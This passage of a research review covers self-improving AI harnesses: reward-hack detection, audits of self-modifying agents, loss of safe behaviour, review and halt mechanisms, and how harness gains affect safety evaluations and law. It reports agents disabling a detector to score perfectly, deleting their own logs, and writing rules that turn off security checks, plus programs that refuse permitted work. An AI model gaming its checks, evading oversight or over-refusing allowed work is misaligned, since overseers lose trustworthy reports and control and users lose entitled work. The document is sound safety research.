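Other research suggests that obvious cheating is easy to detect and less obvious cheating is hard. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, and found that a model judge detected unambiguous cheating very well. Tests that the agent hadn't seen added little. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, used 517 coding sessions, just over half of which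 contained cheating. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection score of 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it compared several. Models had the most trouble with cheating that a reader can recognize only by understanding the task's purpose, but people handled these cases well.

These models are older than the ones Wang and colleagues tested, but comparison may still help. An auditor might notice more by reading several rounds of a harness search together than by reading each round alone.

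### What the audit found in real runs

Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Luna to audit the published records of real systems because it was nearly as accurate as the best models on the first test and cost a small fraction as much. Luna read one iteration at a time. The table gives the share of iterations with at least one finding, the average number of findings per iteration, and the number of findings the final best agent inherited.

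| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | – |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ScientistOne, which automates research, is a borderline case because it doesn't evolve its own harness but its agents can change the workspace where they do their tasks. The published ADAS records don't show which version came from which, so the researchers couldn't trace inheritance.

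In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the two systems with the longest runs, edits that Luna flagged in the first ten iterations were still present in the final agents after 80 to 100 iterations. Runs of 20 iterations or fewer accumulated few flagged edits, and Luna flagged nothing in some of AFlow's final workflows. An edit can persist without having helped, because the search doesn't select against a faulty edit that leaves the score unchanged. Edits that Luna flagged by mistake would also persist, and a longer run has more chances to accumulate them.

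The type of fault varied by system. In Hyperagents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation and half were failures of procedural integrity. Recording accounted for 30% of the findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and execution for 42% in ADAS. Nearly half of AFlow's findings concerned provenance. An auditor that checked only the grading code would therefore miss many of the findings.

However, a flagged edit to evaluation code doesn't necessarily mean that the published score was wrong. Hyperagents kept its official tests fixed in the main experiments, so some of its flagged edits may have affected only the checks that the agent ran on itself.

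### How much the rates can bear

The percentages come from a single auditing model with known error rates. On the planted edits, Luna missed a quarter of the tampering, so the true rates could be higher than the table shows. It also flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits, and an iteration can contain many edits. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among $n$ harmless edits is

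$$1-(1-0.063)^n$$

The chance is about 48% with ten harmless edits and 18% with three, which is about the same as AFlow's rate. Three harmless edits per iteration could therefore account for everything Luna found in AFlow. It would take about 29 harmless edits per iteration to account for ADAS's 84.6%.

The ADAS findings don't look like independent errors, though. If they were, eighteen harmless edits per iteration would produce the observed average of 1.12 findings, but Luna would flag only about 69% of iterations. The actual findings are spread more evenly, which suggests that something recurs in nearly every iteration. That could be a real fault, or a harmless feature that Luna misreads each time. The researchers inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand, which is the right way to tell the two apart, but the headline rates count every finding.

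The share of false flags also depends on how common tampering is. If a fraction $q$ of all edits are tampering, the probability that a flag is correct is

$$\frac{0.749\,q}{0.749\,q+0.063\,(1-q)}$$

About half of the planted edits were tampering, and at that rate 92% of Luna's flags would be correct. If only 5% of real edits were tampering, 38% of its flags would be correct. However, the researchers placed the harmless planted edits in sensitive parts of the code, where mistakes are easy to make, so Luna may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary edits elsewhere.

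Sakana AI, which developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports that its reviews of the system's changes found only attempts to improve coding ability, whereas Luna flagged 63.1% of iterations in the audit. Both could be right, because a reviewer who looks for bad purposes will accept a change that makes the agent's log incomplete by accident, but the audit counts it as a violation.

Sakana AI also reports a much clearer case from a separate experiment, in which the developers asked the system to stop the model from pretending to use tools. Some versions got a perfect score by disabling the detector for fake tool use, even though the instructions forbade it. The developers noticed because the system keeps a record of every change. This is good evidence that real self-improving agents sometimes tamper with their own measurements, but the audit doesn't show how often.

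An audit also needs records that the agent can't change. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which agents inside commercial coding products could alter or delete their own execution logs.

### Scores that go out of date

A score can be correct when the system records it but misleading later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models repeatedly revised small programs that check permission before acting, to make them more efficient. For example, a revised program might reuse an earlier permission decision instead of checking again. Such changes were safe under the original rules, and the programs passed every test.

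After four rounds, the researchers changed the rules so that a decision made elsewhere could cancel a permission without changing the program's stored information. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 then acted without valid permission. The original program, which checked every time, was still correct. Programs optimised by Qwen3 Coder also stayed correct, while those optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse work that was allowed.

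In a second experiment, the researchers ran 48 searches using components of existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. Using the scores recorded before the rule change, 22 searches kept an unsafe program in use through the last of 100 rounds, although every affected archive contained a correct alternative. The unsafe programs had earned high scores under the old rules, and the searches never corrected those scores. In a shorter comparison, the researchers rescored the archives after round 20 and let the searches run on to round 60. None of the 48 searches then selected a program that was unsafe on the original tests, but three selected one that was unsafe on a separate set of tests, so rescoring can miss unsafe behavior that its tests don't cover.

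Rejecting bad edits is not enough if the current version is also bad. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed two replacements for each of 42 programs that had already failed. In 14 of the 84 trials, both replacements failed too. A rule that keeps the current version when no replacement passes left the unsafe program running in all 14. Self-Harness's acceptance gate follows the same rule.

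The programs were small, and the researchers chose a rule change that would break the optimisation. But permissions do change in real software, and any archive that stores old scores could have this fault even if nobody tampers with it.

### Losing safe behaviour

Most harness searches measure success on ordinary tasks, so their scores, even when correct and current, don't show whether the agent still refuses harmful ones. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* with agents that change their own memory, tools or workflow, all of which are parts of a harness.

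In the memory test, a coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B went through three rounds of ordinary bug fixing and saved the strategies it had learned, with no change to its weights. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before this and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In the workflow test, AFlow optimised the steps that Qwen2.5-72B followed on coding problems. The optimised workflow only made three attempts and combined them into one answer, yet refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final step tended to choose the most detailed attempt, which for a malicious request was often the most harmful one. Choosing among several attempts is also a common way to raise benchmark scores, so a search that rewards only those scores would probably keep such a step.

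Agents that made and reused their own tools behaved unsafely in 65.5% of tests, averaged over eight models. In about half of these cases the tool itself had a security flaw, and in the others the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The 65.5% rate doesn't show that making and reusing tools reduces safety, because the study had no comparison group of agents that wrote new code for every task.

A customer-service agent in the same study was stable for about 50 rounds of simulated conversations. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its behaviour had deteriorated sharply.

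Simple warnings helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its saved strategies as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the last step of the AFlow workflow raised that workflow's refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

One possible explanation is that any long prompt makes a model less careful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) by replacing the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. All the saved experience came from harmless tasks. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful requests in a web browser.

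| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra instructions, same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra length made little difference, so the content of the experience must be responsible. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, and found that the saved notes mostly explained how to complete a task and rarely covered when to stop. Retrieving more notes at once made the agent less safe, even though each note was harmless. In a simulated household, harmful behaviour rose early for all seven models tested and never returned to its starting level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

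The agents in both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may lose less. The rate rose even for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest starting rate in the table and the smallest increase.

Saved notes can also carry an attack into later tasks. According to Shah and Kathrotia, other researchers found that a few poisoned training tasks could lead a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that turn off security checks in later, clean tasks.

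In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, adding examples of refusals to the agents' memory reduced harm, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests. A search that rewarded only refusals would therefore favour an agent that does nothing. In their permission experiments, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by requiring a program to do all the permitted work and block everything else.

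## How can people review and limit what a builder changes?

A person can read a harness edit, test it and undo it, which is hard to do with a change to a model's weights. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, applies this point to lenders. Bank supervisors expect every change to a model to have a cause, a test result, someone who approved it and a way to reverse it. A harness edit can meet all four requirements because it changes particular lines of text or code, which can be restored. A weight update changes many numbers at once, and nobody can split it into separate changes with separate reasons. Akhtyamov concludes that a lender should let an AI system change its harness and nothing else.

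Under this restriction, the system can learn only what instructions and code can express. Even a full record of the edits doesn't make the system's behaviour repeatable, because the company that hosts the model can update it while the harness stays the same, and a tool can return different data from one day to the next. To reproduce an old decision, an investigator would need the same model version, the same settings and the recorded replies of every tool.

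### Why the edits are still hard to review

Self-improving agents can produce more edits than people have time to read. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes a harness whose agent rewrites its own code. The longest-running public copy, an agent called Hope, takes suggestions from people and decides for itself which to act on. In 161 days it made 1,085 changes to itself, nearly seven a day, and other AI models reviewed 1,522 attempted edits. A person who spent half an hour on each attempt would need almost five hours every day. *Layered Mutability* (2026) recommends that review keep pace with the changes, so if an agent updates its memory after every task, someone needs to review it just as often. By the same reasoning, a compliance certificate issued at deployment is of little use if the agent can change afterwards.

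The code is also unfamiliar to reviewers, since the agent wrote 94.2% of Hope's changes, in a system of 175,755 lines. Even in a harness written by people, a single behaviour can depend on code in several files, and a reviewer may miss some of it. *Harness Handbook* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a guide that lists a harness's behaviours and links each one to the code that produces it. After every code change, their system updates the affected entries and sets aside any whose link no longer leads to existing code.

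To test the guide, DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned 30 changes to each of two harnesses, Codex and Terminus-2, with and without it. Three models then judged the plans. On Codex, the judges preferred the plans made with the guide in 38.3% of comparisons and those made without it in 28.3%. On Terminus-2, the figures were 45.6% and 26.7%. The remaining comparisons were ties. Measured against plans by Claude Opus 4.8, the planner picked none of the right files for 37.0% of the Codex requests without the guide and 14.8% with it. Measured against plans by GPT-5.5, the rate was 21.4% either way.

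The planner and the judges were all AI models, so the experiment doesn't show that the guide helps a human reviewer. Wang and colleagues mention auditing only as a possible further use. Models also wrote the descriptions in the guide, so a reviewer who reads them but not the code is relying on a model's account of what the code does.

Some edits do harm only in combination. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives an invented example in which an agent changes a test so that it accepts incomplete output, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. A reviewer who sees these edits weeks apart might pass the first two as routine.

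### Five edits that passed and a sixth that failed

In *HarnessX*, Claude Opus 4.6 builds harnesses for other models, and an acceptance gate rejects any edit that makes the target model fail a task it had solved before. In one run, the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which handled simulated customer-service conversations for a telecom company and had to follow the company's rules. The builder added a reminder to the harness in each of rounds 2 to 7, and all six passed the gate. Compliance with the rules rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6 as new reminders began to conflict with old ones, and to 80.7% in round 7.

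The gate missed the damage partly because it counted a task as solved if either of the target's two tries succeeded. When the chance of success on one try falls from 90% to 70%, the chance of at least one success in two tries falls only from 99% to 91%. The reminders could therefore make the target much less reliable on many tasks before the gate recorded a failure.

Small test sets hide slow losses too. Suppose a harness solves 60% of 100 tasks. The standard error of that score, the typical size of its random variation, is

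$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{100}}\approx 4.9 \text{ points}$$

An edit that lowers the success rate by two points is hard to detect in this noise. Five such edits lower the true rate by 10 points, to 50%, and even a direct comparison of the first and last versions may not show the loss clearly. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 7 points, so a 10-point loss is only 1.4 standard errors. With 400 tasks per version it would be 2.9, which is unlikely to be chance. Detecting a single two-point loss at two standard errors would take about 4,800 tasks per version. Running both versions on the same tasks cancels some of the noise and reduces the number of tasks needed, but detecting the accumulated loss still takes far fewer tasks than detecting each small one. A system can check for accumulated loss by regularly comparing the current harness with a much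 older one.

In the telecom run, such a comparison would probably have worked. Compliance had already dropped 5.3 points from its best level before the sixth reminder, but the gate checked for failures on individual tasks and had no rule limiting how far compliance could fall below the best earlier version.

The system recovered by round 9, when the builder replaced the accumulated reminders with a structural change. It did not recover on GAIA, a set of research questions, where its score with GPT-5.4 as the target fell from 73.8% in round 4 to 49.5% at the end of the 15-round run. A second version kept several harnesses and sent each task to the one with the best record on similar tasks. It finished at 87.4%, but it gives people several harnesses to review instead of one. All of these scores come from the tasks the builder was working on.

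### Graders and logs outside the editable part

To prevent harness tampering, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading programs and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei and colleagues allow the builder to revise the checks that the harness runs on its own work, but not the final assessment or the records behind it.

According to *AgentKernel* (2026), when oversight code runs in the same process as the agent, other code in that process can in principle bypass it. The paper names Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which enforces policies on agents, as a system with this weakness.

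*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a system in which the agent can write new rules for itself, but its tools can't access the evaluator, the gate, the past sessions used for testing or the record of accepted rules. The design relies on the agent not trying to get around these limits. The system also can't detect damage to behaviour that doesn't appear in the past sessions.

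Akhtyamov's log adds protection against later changes. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who removes or reorders entries breaks the chain. All 43,814 entries from the experiments passed a check of the chain. The chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. Someone who controlled the whole log could also rebuild the chain without being detected, unless a copy of the latest fingerprint was stored elsewhere.

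A protected grader still needs data on the errors that matter. Akhtyamov simulated a lender's system that flags customers for legal or reputational risks. After a change in the rules, the old harness flagged too many people. Analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they see nearly all of the false alarms and few of the missed risks. An edit that just flags fewer people therefore looks like an improvement.

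The full gate tested edits on past cases with correct labels. It accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of them increased errors on a second set of past cases. Without that gate, the system accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. It accepted 550 of 5,353 proposals, and 309 of those increased the true number of errors. In 49 of the 90 runs, the system ended up missing more than 10% of the people it should have flagged. The gap between 0 and 309 is a more useful finding than the zero itself, which Akhtyamov acknowledges is a weak result because the two sets of past cases are so alike that an edit that works on one will nearly always work on the other. The edits were also chosen at random from a fixed list, whereas a language model would propose a wider range of changes.

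### Permissions that no edit can widen

If an agent gains a new tool after someone has approved the agent, it may be able to do things the approval did not cover. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that installs a software package and can then do anything the package can do. If hidden instructions on a web page caused the installation, the attacker has expanded what the agent can do for the rest of the session.

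People can limit a builder by storing permissions where it cannot edit them, so that a new tool runs with the existing permissions. Wei and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions it needs, for a limited time, and say that creating a new capability should not give the agent new authority.

The system in *Federation over Harness* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, 2026) gives the builder a lot of freedom but keeps access permissions fixed. The builder is a central agent that rewrites its own harness and the one shared by many client agents, and no validation scores decide which versions to keep. Besides the permissions, people control the agent through two plain-text guides that describe what it may change. Shah and Kathrotia warn that written safety rules are weaker than sandbox controls unless code blocks the forbidden actions.

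In HarnessX, some checks can restrain the target agent but not the builder, because the builder can change them. The builder can write code that runs before a tool call and changes the call's approval flag. It can also edit the part of the harness that stops the agent from looping or overspending.

Fixed permissions don't stop an agent from misusing the access it has, and they can fail to detect a change of model. Razzhigaev and colleagues point out that an agent which chooses its own model provider could switch to a model that is more capable or refuses less, without any visible change for users. Ouroboros therefore records the choice of model as a configuration change that people can audit.

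### A manifest and a way back for every edit

In HarnessX, each proposed edit comes with a manifest that lists the parts the edit changes, its intended effect, and the tasks that should improve or get worse. The gate rejects any edit with an incomplete manifest. The system keeps an earlier version to return to for each accepted edit, and it archives rejected edits with the reason for rejection.

A manifest helps a reviewer because its predictions can turn out to be wrong. In one run on ALFWorld, the share of predicted changes that came true fell from 80% in round 3 to zero in round 7, which suggests that the builder had run out of useful edits to the instructions.

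A prediction can also come true for a bad reason. In a GAIA run with Sonnet 4.6, the builder predicted that an edit would help the target find information, and the score rose from 74.8% to 79.6%. The traces from the next round showed that the target had passed some of the newly solved tasks by exploiting patterns in the format that the grader accepted. The builder noticed and restricted the new tool two rounds after adding it. Reviewers therefore need the traces as well as the manifest, which contains only what the builder expected.

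Rollback works only if something triggers it. HarnessX could have returned to its round 4 harness during the long decline on GAIA, but it had no rule for when to do so. Rollback also has to cover everything that came from the bad version. For Wei and colleagues, that includes the skills, memories and cached data that an agent derived from it, and other teams that may have copied a faulty skill from a shared library. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording where each stored memory came from, which would make this easier. Restoring the code can't undo effects outside the software, such as a robot's damage to an object or a patient's missed chance of treatment.

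### Human approval for risky edits

HarnessX can hold an edit for human approval if its risk exceeds a set level, but its developers did not use this feature in their experiments. In Akhtyamov's simulation, the gate's own account approves every change, though whoever deploys the system can choose to require human approval. Fu and colleagues list human oversight of safety-critical actions as an open problem in their survey. These projects therefore provide no evidence on how many bad edits a human approver would catch, or how soon an approver who receives nine requests a day would stop reading them.

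The telecom run also suggests that a threshold for single edits is not enough, because each added reminder looks low-risk, even the sixth. A better rule could count the changes since a person last approved the harness, or refer an edit to a person when it is the fifth in a row of the same type. Changes to tests, permissions and approval steps deserve human attention whatever their size. If every such change went to a person, the invented agent that weakened its own controls would have been stopped at its first step.

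### A halt that the agent can't reach

Hope's operator can stop the agent by sending the command "/panic" through a separate channel that requires a login. A supervisor program outside the agent's code reads the command before the agent does and ends all the agent's processes. The agent's spending limit is also outside its control. By August 2026, the agent had spent $110,600 on model use.

Razzhigaev and colleagues report no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown. In one incident, however, nearly all of the agent's unsaved code changes were deleted, and a rescue mechanism in its own code activated before the operator reset the system. The mechanism worked as intended, but the researchers cite the incident as a reason to keep the operator's controls separate from any recovery code that the agent can rewrite.

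A halt helps only when someone notices a problem. The decline on GAIA took 11 rounds with no single dramatic failure, so an operator who was not watching the scores would have had no reason to intervene. Physical systems need limits that act without an operator. For robots, Wei and colleagues recommend keeping force and speed limits and the emergency stop outside the part that the builder can edit.

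### Can AI reviewers do the checking?

Ouroboros relies mainly on AI reviewers. When the agent proposes a change to its own code, a program runs some basic checks, takes a fingerprint of the change and sends the change to several models for review. The program then checks the fingerprint again, so the agent can't alter the change during the review. If too few reviewers respond, the change can't get a clean pass. The reviewers judge the change against a written constitution, which the agent can't delete.

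The owner's settings determine how strong these controls are. One mode blocks all changes to the agent's code, another allows ordinary changes but protects the files that govern the agent, and the most permissive also allows changes to those files after review. A separate setting determines whether one reviewer considers the whole codebase or the panel sees only the proposed change. The second option is cheaper but leaves out the reviewer best placed to notice a conflict with older code.

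The panel recently blocked 63.5% of the attempted changes, so the reviewers do not approve everything, but this does not establish that the blocked changes were harmful or the accepted ones safe. Hope is also a single agent with no comparison group. Ouroboros scored 86.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with self-editing switched off, so that score is not evidence about the controls either.

Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that AI reviewers can share the agent's blind spots. Suppose each reviewer misses 15% of bad edits, roughly the rate at which the best auditors missed planted tampering. Three reviewers would all miss about 0.3% of bad edits if their mistakes were independent, but still 15% if they all made the same mistakes. The researchers don't report how much their reviewers' mistakes overlap, so it is unknown how much better a panel is than a single reviewer.

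In HarnessX, the reviewer was the same model as the builder. Before the sixth telecom reminder, it rightly raised the concern that all five earlier edits were of the same type. It approved the new edit anyway, because the gate had recorded no losses and 41 of the 45 task changes predicted in earlier rounds had come true. A fixed rule that sent such warnings to a person would have made better use of the reviewer.

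Using AI reviewers is probably the only way to get every edit read when there are several a day. They can narrow down what people need to look at, and code can enforce the limits that should never change. But the evidence doesn't support letting AI reviewers decide alone on changes that affect permissions, grading or user safety.

### What people still have to decide

People have to define what counts as a correct result. Akhtyamov ran the gate again with past cases still labelled under the old rule. It rejected all 8,490 proposed edits, including the exactly correct harness 470 times, because the right change counted as a mistake under the old rule. Someone therefore has to write the new rule as a program that relabels the past cases. If that person misunderstands the rule, the search will optimise for the wrong rule.

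People also have to decide how many new errors an edit may introduce. Akhtyamov's gate allowed an edit to break at most 0.5% of the cases that the harness had handled correctly. When the rules changed most drastically, the system reached the correct harness in only 5 of 10 runs, because random errors alone pushed the right edit over the limit. With a limit of 1%, all 10 runs succeeded and the gate accepted no harmful edits. But a looser limit also leaves more room for slow decline like that seen in HarnessX. The choice depends on how bad a missed risk is compared with a false alarm, which is for the lender and its supervisors to judge.

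People also have to decide which changes an AI system may make without a new approval. The EU AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, with obligations that apply from December 2027. If a provider describes in advance how a system that keeps learning will change, changes within that description don't count as a substantial modification. Akhtyamov suggests that a fixed list of editable parts and a fixed gate would fit this rule, though no regulator has assessed the idea. The guidance that US bank regulators issued in April 2026 excludes AI agents.

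Such a description would be hard to write for the system in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, because the model could rewrite almost all of its own harness. That freedom suits a research experiment, but for decisions about credit, medical care or public benefits, Wei and colleagues want qualified professionals to authorise important changes. They also recommend recording which version of the rules produced each decision, so that the people affected can appeal.

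## What does a safety evaluation show if the harness keeps improving?

Before releasing a powerful model, developers test whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, or could act outside human control. They release it if the results stay below a chosen threshold. But a model can attempt most of these tasks only inside a harness, so each score measures the model and harness together. Shah and Kathrotia's builder raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score eightfold without changing its weights. A better harness could likewise raise a model's score for a dangerous ability after the model has passed its safety test.

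Let $S(f,H)$ be the expected score of model $f$ in harness $H$ on such a test. Evaluators can measure only the best score among the harnesses they try, $\mathcal{H}_{\text{test}}$. The risk at a later time $t$ depends on the best score among all the harnesses that anyone has built by then, $\mathcal{H}_t$:

$$\hat C=\max_{H\in\mathcal{H}_{\text{test}}} S(f,H) \qquad\qquad C_t=\max_{H\in\mathcal{H}_t} S(f,H)$$

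While the weights stay the same, $C_t$ can rise but not fall, because old harnesses remain available when new ones appear.

A harness can also change what a model will do. The coding agent refused far fewer malicious requests once it had saved notes from ordinary bug fixing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) warns that multiple-choice tests can misrepresent a model's real risks. Its highest priority for further work is tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, where misjudging the risk could be catastrophic.

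### Rankings that change with the harness

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this dependence. It covers five models in each of four harnesses, plus Claude Code and Codex with their own makers' models, on three benchmarks, for a total of 66 combinations. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line problems, which of the two leading models ranked first depended on the harness.

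| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 of 63 | 31 of 63 | +5 |
| openJiuwen | 26 of 63 | 34 of 63 | −8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 of 63 | 33 of 63 | −11 |
| PI | 19 of 63 | 38 of 63 | −19 |

Claude's lead in OpenHands could be chance, since only one run per task is counted for each model and the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 tasks. The gap between the models changes by 24 tasks between OpenHands and PI, which is about three times its standard error, so the evidence that the gap depends on the harness is much stronger than the evidence that the ranking reverses.

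Li and colleagues traced some of the differences to how harnesses report failures. PI's shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck in a final command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most of its commands, so the missing default harmed it less. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors, which ended 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without its content. A tester who saw only the final scores would have attributed these failures to a lack of ability.

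Other comparisons found smaller effects or a different pattern. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates moved by at most 8 points, mostly within the noise, and Qwen led in all three harnesses. But tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse model rankings within a benchmark. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of game programming, every model had its highest solve rate in Claude Code.

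The model maker's own harness is not a reliable choice either. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of Li and colleagues' three benchmarks, and Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. But Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoX* that Claude Code and Codex did best with their makers' models, while the researchers' own harness did best with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. These studies did not test dangerous abilities, but they give safety evaluators a reason to try more than one harness.

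### Bringing out a model's full ability

Capability elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published early instructions for this (METR, 2024). Under these instructions, evaluators improve their set-up on one group of tasks and take the final score from another. The score should represent what the model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", which means improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning or a better harness. These improvements are included because people who misuse a model may modify it first.

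Evaluators give the model suitable tools, adjust its prompts and sometimes fine-tune it. If the developer provides a version with its refusals removed, they test that too. They also read the records of failed runs to separate real failures from faults in the set-up. In one of its own evaluations, METR found that the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks.

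Evaluation results also depend on how much computation a system can use. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of tasks that frontier models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. AISI now tests at several token limits and checks whether the score is still rising at the highest one.

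A better harness can have the same effect as a larger token budget. In separate cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. If that holds, a harness that does the same work with an eighth of the tokens would add about as many points as three doublings of the budget. AISI could not say precisely how much of its results came from the harness and how much from the model.

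Automatic harness search gives evaluators a new way to elicit a model's abilities. They could run a system such as Meta-Harness on a test of dangerous abilities and see how far the score rises, which would take hours instead of weeks of manual work. The resulting harness would need the same checks for shortcuts as any other AI-built harness, and a search that stops early would understate what the model can do.

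Even a thorough search can't prove that the harness it found is the best one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the assumptions behind elicitation and calls its effectiveness "a messy empirical question". A commenter on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* describes a dilemma in which evaluators either miss abilities and create false confidence, or do public work that makes models more capable. Evaluators could reduce the second problem by publishing the score but not the harness.

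### Safety margins and repeated tests

Evaluators can allow for later harnesses by leaving a margin. If $T$ is the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous and $m$ is the margin, the model passes only if

$$\hat C + m < T$$

The result remains valid as long as later harnesses add no more than the margin $m$. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the measured score is 35% and $m$ is 10 points. The model passes because 35% plus the margin is 45%, which is below the threshold. Its score would stay below the threshold with a new harness that adds 8 points, but one that adds 16 would raise it to 51%.

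If harness work adds $g$ points a month, a margin of $m$ points lasts $m/g$ months. At 2 points a month, a 10-point margin lasts five months, and evaluators should retest before then. But gains from automatic search don't arrive steadily. A search that takes an afternoon could use up the whole margin, so evaluators also need to retest after any large change to the harness.

Evaluators already reuse and recheck earlier conclusions. METR had judged that incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks from automating AI research or from models copying themselves beyond human control. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR took new measurements and checked for important changes to the model's training and its "affordances", the things it could do with its tools and access. METR concluded that the new model was a low-risk improvement. That check came with a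 new model, but a harness can change between models without any announcement.

The size of the margin is a weak point in company practice. Large developers publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities would count as dangerous and how they would respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of 25% for how it accounts for post-training enhancements. The framework mentions a "safety buffer" and says the company "may run early warning evaluations more frequently" if progress makes the buffer inadequate. The framework gives little detail on how the company sets the buffer, and "may" leaves the decision to run more frequent evaluations to the company.

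### What the rules attach to

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could begin enforcing those duties on August 2, 2026. The relevant part of the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the providers of models "and not AI systems". Even so, it brings the harness in at three points:

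- Evaluations must match the tools and scaffolding that the provider expects people to use with the model, and the elicitation skills of people who might misuse it.
- The safety margin must allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability.
- Providers must update their risk report if they have reason to believe that its safety case no longer holds. The examples include "access to additional tools" and material changes in how people integrate the model into AI systems.

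An update requires a new full risk assessment, which the provider must finish before release if it is deliberately changing the model. The code treats versions "with access to different tools" as versions of a model, so a new harness that adds powerful tools would probably count as a new version. It is less clear whether a harness that only rearranges prompts would. In both cases, the provider has to act only if the change materially undermines its case for safety, and a gain well within the margin would not. The code refers to the model's abilities rather than to single edits, so a provider should consider the combined effect of many small edits.

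The requirement to match misusers' skills also becomes harder to meet as builders improve. In Evo-Bench, a useful harness cost less than $40 to build. A provider that tests only with a simple harness can no longer assume that amateurs would be limited to one too.

Companies that build on someone else's model have fewer duties. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Building a new harness uses no training compute. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, concludes that companies below this limit are providers only of AI systems. Their harness changes may still fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring. The original developer stays responsible for the model, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025),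 another law firm's summary, notes that the developer's later work on it never creates a new model in the legal sense.

California's SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not define that phrase. A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and "other material modifications", which suggests that the legislators had changes to the weights in mind. But the law also defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system" whose outputs can influence its surroundings, and a model in a harness fits that description. Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they determine that a model has changed enough to count as substantially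 modified. For now, then, each company largely decides for itself whether a new harness counts.

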